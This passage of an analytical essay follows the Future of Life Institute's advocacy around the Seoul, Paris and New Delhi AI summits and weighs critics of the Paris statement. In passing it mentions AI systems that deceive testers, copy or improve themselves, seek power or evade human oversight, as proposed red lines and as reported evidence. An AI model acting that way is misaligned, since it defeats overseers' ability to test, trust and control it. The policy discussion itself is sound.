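The summit's subject had clearly become broader, but the agenda does not show who wanted the change. South Korea, as host, is the obvious candidate. CSIS reports that the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted to expand the discussion to innovation and inclusivity. The researchers and trade unions who had complained that Bletchley neglected present harms also had reason to want a wider programme, and they did not speak for the industry.

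At least one company's public position only partly fits the charge. On the eve of the summit, Google DeepMind (2024) suggested that governments agree on a roadmap for standard tests of frontier models and warned against a "patchwork" of national testing and governance regimes. A company hoping to delay national laws might well give that warning, but Google DeepMind was also asking for more attention to frontier models. Companies may say something else to officials in private, though Tegmark would need records of those conversations to prove it.

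AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, accuses the industry of the opposite. It argues that AI executives promote talk of existential risk themselves, and that this has served them better than calling for more research served the tobacco industry. The two accusations could be true of different companies, but not of the industry as a whole. On the underlying dispute, Tegmark said that policymakers can and should deal with present harms and growing risks together.

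### Bello's verdict

Bello also attended the summit, and on 29 May she wrote on X, "I think it was a success." FLI printed this in its newsletter directly below its account of Tegmark's complaint.

Her verdict is fairly accurate when compared with the requests she had published nine days earlier. The safety institutes had a plan to cooperate, the scientific report would continue, and ministers had promised to work on shared thresholds. The main request left unmet was for binding guardrails.

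Both views can be right, because Tegmark wanted regulation and Seoul produced none, while Bello had mostly asked for cooperation and got a good deal of it. They conflict only if Tegmark meant that governments had stopped discussing the gravest risks, which would be wrong because the ministers at Seoul were more specific about AI that evades human oversight than the governments at Bletchley had been. The agenda still included severe risks, but it now covered other subjects too, and the ministers had put off discussing thresholds until the summit in France.

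## The Paris summit and FLI's criticism of the turn from safety

The companies' safety frameworks and the ministers' work on risk thresholds were due by the Paris summit. FLI built on them in its requests to President Emmanuel Macron and his AI envoy, Anne Bouverot. It released an interim set of requests on 26 November 2024 and a final set on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened.

### What FLI asked for

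In *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, Bello (2024) grouped the requests under Macron's headings of science, solutions and standards. Under science she proposed three additions to the programme. Independent experts would discuss how likely loss of control is and how to prevent it. The hosts would stage a live demonstration of a dangerous capability, such as AI's power to persuade voters. Two safety institutes, perhaps the Japanese and the British, would test the same advanced model for the same risk and present their results, so that participants could see where their methods differed.

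As one solution, Bello wanted Chinese experts to have time in the ministers' session to present their research, because other governments know American research far better.

The most practical request was to include the Seoul commitments in the EU's draft code of practice for complying with the AI Act. This would give the voluntary commitments legal weight without a new treaty or agency, a much quicker way to get binding rules than FLI's 2023 proposals. It would only work in the EU, so Bello also wanted other countries to write the commitments into their own laws.

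FLI also asked France to establish five red lines:

- autonomous replication or improvement, meaning that an AI system copies or upgrades itself;
- power seeking;
- assisting weapon development;
- cyberattacks;
- deception.

FLI linked replication, power seeking and deception to loss of control. It presented the whole list as an emerging consensus among leading experts from China and the West, but it didn't define the terms or propose what should happen when a system does something on the list. Deception is especially hard to define, because a usable rule would have to allow a model to bluff in a card game but not to lie to its testers.

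The final version repeats nearly all of this. The Future of Life Institute added the newly completed International AI Safety Report to its account of progress and cited recent Chinese models as a further reason to involve China. It also added requests that governments hold future summits on a regular schedule, because companies were developing new models faster, and consider splitting them into two tracks. One track would cover general-purpose AI and mainly involve the countries with critical AI capabilities and their large companies, and the other would cover uses of AI in the public interest.

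Two tracks would protect talks about the most powerful systems from a crowded agenda like the French one. But the plan would leave most countries out of the main talks, although FLI had insisted before Bletchley that there should be no "second-tier" participants.

Besides its monthly AI Safety Breakfasts, FLI had co-hosted a symposium at the Sorbonne. Just before the summit, Tegmark was still hopeful in public. In an AFP report carried by The News International (2025), he praised France as a champion of international collaboration and called the summit a "big fork in the road". He again wanted developers to first prove to government experts that their systems were safe, this time comparing AI with nuclear reactors instead of medicines.

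### What the governments signed

By then the text was nearly finished. In the week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January. The final AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) differs from it only in details, such as a list of the countries behind one project and a note limiting the statement to civilian AI. FLI's final recommendations therefore came a week too late to change the wording. Its interim recommendations came in time, but the statement reflects little of them.

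The signatories used the same three headings as FLI (science, solutions and standards) but put different content under them. Under solutions, they wanted to focus on open AI models, whose release FLI had proposed to limit in 2023. They listed "safe" among the qualities AI should have, and safety among the subjects for a "global reflection". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was AI's threat to information integrity.

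The statement sets no red lines or thresholds and does not provide for independent audits. The computer scientist Alistair Knott notes in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* that it does not even mention the International AI Safety Report. The lack of thresholds is just as striking, given what the ministers had promised at Seoul.

Most of the concrete plans concerned other subjects. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform to support AI in the public interest. The platform is fairly close to one of FLI's minor requests, an independent foundation with a fund for small models built for specific uses. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according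 to CSIS.

Some of what FLI wanted happened, but away from the main stage. Bello had expected the hosts to present the International AI Safety Report in Paris. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, they relegated it to a side event while company executives featured more prominently. China's new AI safety body held its own event and invited Tegmark, who argued for more cooperation between China and the United States. Several companies had published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, but CSIS reports that none presented one at the summit.

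The signatories did not commit to another summit either. They named several forthcoming meetings but not the next summit in the series, which India was to host. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

### How FLI responded

The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Paris AI Summit Train Wreck* that Tegmark was "irate" about the leaked draft. Stuart Russell, the first speaker at FLI's breakfasts, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

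Knott quotes Tegmark's main objection, that the Paris text "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" on smarter-than-human AI reached at Bletchley. Tegmark was right about the politics, since the Bletchley signatories had recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and the Paris signatories did not repeat this. But he exaggerated the consensus, because the governments at Bletchley were concerned with highly capable models in general, and scientists still disagreed about how dangerous smarter-than-human AI was.

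FLI then called on countries not to sign. According to CSIS, it did so because the text was extremely vague and lacked ambition. Some civil society groups disagreed. In Paris, organisations outside government could also sign, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, the consumer group BEUC and the Partnership on AI did.

After the summit, Tegmark told TIME that it was "a real belly-flop" and that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". He told the Financial Times that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley, a remark that Mark MacCarthy (2025) takes as his theme in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. The hosts certainly dropped Bletchley's main subject, but it is less clear whether they meant to undo its results, since they praised the earlier summits in the statement.

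Tegmark wrote in a Deccan Herald column that governments should have addressed the security concerns in the International AI Safety Report. He said they should also have turned the voluntary commitments into a duty to run safety tests before releasing new systems and to share the results.

Tegmark described the declaration as "appeasing words that lack substance" and said that its weakness had led countries not to sign, in a statement to Euronews quoted in Pascale Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'*. He wanted the next summit to "reset the conversation". Brakel expressed a similar view on BBC World, where, according to FLI's summary, he discussed how a "missed opportunity" had resulted in the American and British refusals to sign.

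FLI then shifted the blame from the text to the countries that refused to sign it. Its next newsletter, *Meet PERCEY*, described the refusals as "another miss" for cooperation. This is hard to reconcile with FLI's having asked countries to refuse. FLI could consistently have believed that a strong text with every signature was best and that refusing a weak text was second best. But in that case the missed opportunity was the text, as Brakel and Tegmark had said, and the United States and Britain had done what FLI asked.

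### Why the United States and Britain refused

The British government's stated reasons were close to FLI's in that both considered the declaration too vague and too weak on security. A spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The government did not object that the declaration was voluntary or that it left out loss of control.

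Britain may have had other motives. John Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI suggest in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that it wanted to stay aligned with the United States and already preferred a less cautious approach to regulation than the EU's. But the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was reported at the time to be planning a law that would make companies submit their models for government testing, which counts against the second motive. Such a law would be closer to FLI's position than anything in the Paris statement.

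The United States gave no specific reason for not signing the summit statement. CSIS reports that the US government disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. FLI, by contrast, objected that the statement asked too little of AI companies.

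Tegmark's claim that countries declined to sign because the text was weak therefore fits Britain's stated reasons but not the American ones. A stronger text, with red lines and mandatory tests, would probably have been even less acceptable to Vance. FLI wanted binding rules and the participation of both leading AI powers, and France probably could not have delivered both in February 2025.

The blogger Zvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, goes further and accuses the American delegation of demanding the removal of the safety content and then refusing to sign anyway. He quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who claimed that the Americans had also ruled out any mention of the UN or AI's environmental impact. The final text mentions both the UN and AI's energy impact, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is at best partly right. But if Zvi is right about the safety content, some of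 FLI's anger at the French hosts was misdirected.

### The case for a wider agenda

Bouverot defended the French approach before the summit. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," she told AFP, because the opportunities were real too. This is a reasonable aim, and FLI itself had called for public-interest AI. But elsewhere Bouverot dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Transformer objected that evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI systems was already mounting.

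Tegmark answered, according to AFP, that only six years earlier many people had thought an AI with ChatGPT's command of language was science fiction. The example shows that sounding like science fiction is a poor reason to dismiss a prediction, but it doesn't show that this prediction is true. To show that, Tegmark needs evidence like that in the International AI Safety Report.

Vance talked more about the costs of caution. He told the summit that the AI future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that established companies often ask for safety rules, and said governments should ask whether those rules help the public or the companies. Tasioulas and colleagues took this concern seriously but doubted that the Trump administration would act on it by enforcing competition law against the big technology companies.

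Critics had raised the same objection to FLI's licensing plan after Bletchley, and Brakel had accepted there was a trade-off. Not everyone pressing for rules in Paris was an incumbent. FLI sells no AI models and funds academic work on reducing the concentration of power in the industry. Zvi also disputes the premise, saying that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon have all opposed the relevant regulations, in public and in private. At Seoul, Tegmark had accused the industry of using its influence to delay regulation, so he and Vance both distrusted the big companies but disagreed about what they were lobbying for.

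Tegmark also rejected the idea that safety rules would deprive the world of most of AI's benefits. At a conference in Paris just before the summit, he argued that healthcare and other useful applications need only "tool AI", systems built to help with particular tasks, and not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people in every field. Knott records that Tegmark called the race to AGI a "suicide race" that both China and the United States had a selfish interest in stopping. The distinction between tool AI and AGI is appealing but difficult to apply in law, because companies often build specialised products on the same general-purpose models they are trying to make more powerful.

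MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the summit for a different reason. He thinks AI models need more testing and that fear of extinction gets in the way. In his view, politicians adopted the vague term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse "science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them. The term let them placate people who feared extinction while dealing with the dangers he considers real: disinformation, cyberattacks, and non-experts making chemical or biological weapons. He notes that the British and American safety institutes had already examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic for such risks before release, and he wants that work to continue.

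MacCarthy also called the American and British refusals to sign the statement a missed opportunity to help push extinction risk aside for good. FLI read the statement in much the same way but opposed signing it.

MacCarthy's argument has two weaknesses. The statement he wanted them to sign does not mention weapons or cyberattacks either, so it neglects two of his three urgent dangers as well as the ones FLI raises. He also dismisses loss of control as far-fetched without giving a reason. Testers can check whether a model deceives them or copies itself, so some of the warning signs are as testable as his own examples. His argument about priorities is stronger, because testing capacity is limited and a dangerous capability in an existing model needs attention first. Tegmark, however, told The Guardian that next year's AI is the one to worry about.

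Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the shift away from existential threats because the statement covered human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and work. An article on the website eTrade for all praised the move from speculative long-term risks to jobs and the public good as "a leap forward", even though its author saw the summit as a deliberate reduction in ambition. FLI did not object to these subjects as such. Tegmark had said after Seoul that governments could deal with present harms and growing risks together, and two-track summits would have been one way to do it.

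But even people who work on present harms were largely disappointed. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, welcomed the energy observatory but complained that on fundamental rights the signatories had only promised to keep talking. The Oxford ethicists, despite their praise, regretted that the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI. France had dropped the subject FLI cared most about but secured few government commitments on the subjects that replaced it.

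### From Paris to New Delhi

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. CSIS sees the change as another sign that governments were abandoning the idea of AI safety, while MacCarthy thinks the new name described the institute's work more accurately than the old one.

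The institute's new name is weak evidence that it has changed what it tests. The government's examples omit loss of control, which FLI puts first, but include two of the dangers behind FLI's red lines. FLI also used the language of security. Tegmark had criticised the Paris statement for neglecting security threats and wanted the next summit to work towards "secure, controllable, and beneficial AI".

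That summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), 86 countries signed the declaration, including the United States and China, which had not both signed a summit text since Bletchley. This repaired some of the damage done in Paris. But the signatories made no concrete commitment to regulate AI and again relied on voluntary initiatives, so Tegmark did not get the reset he had asked for.
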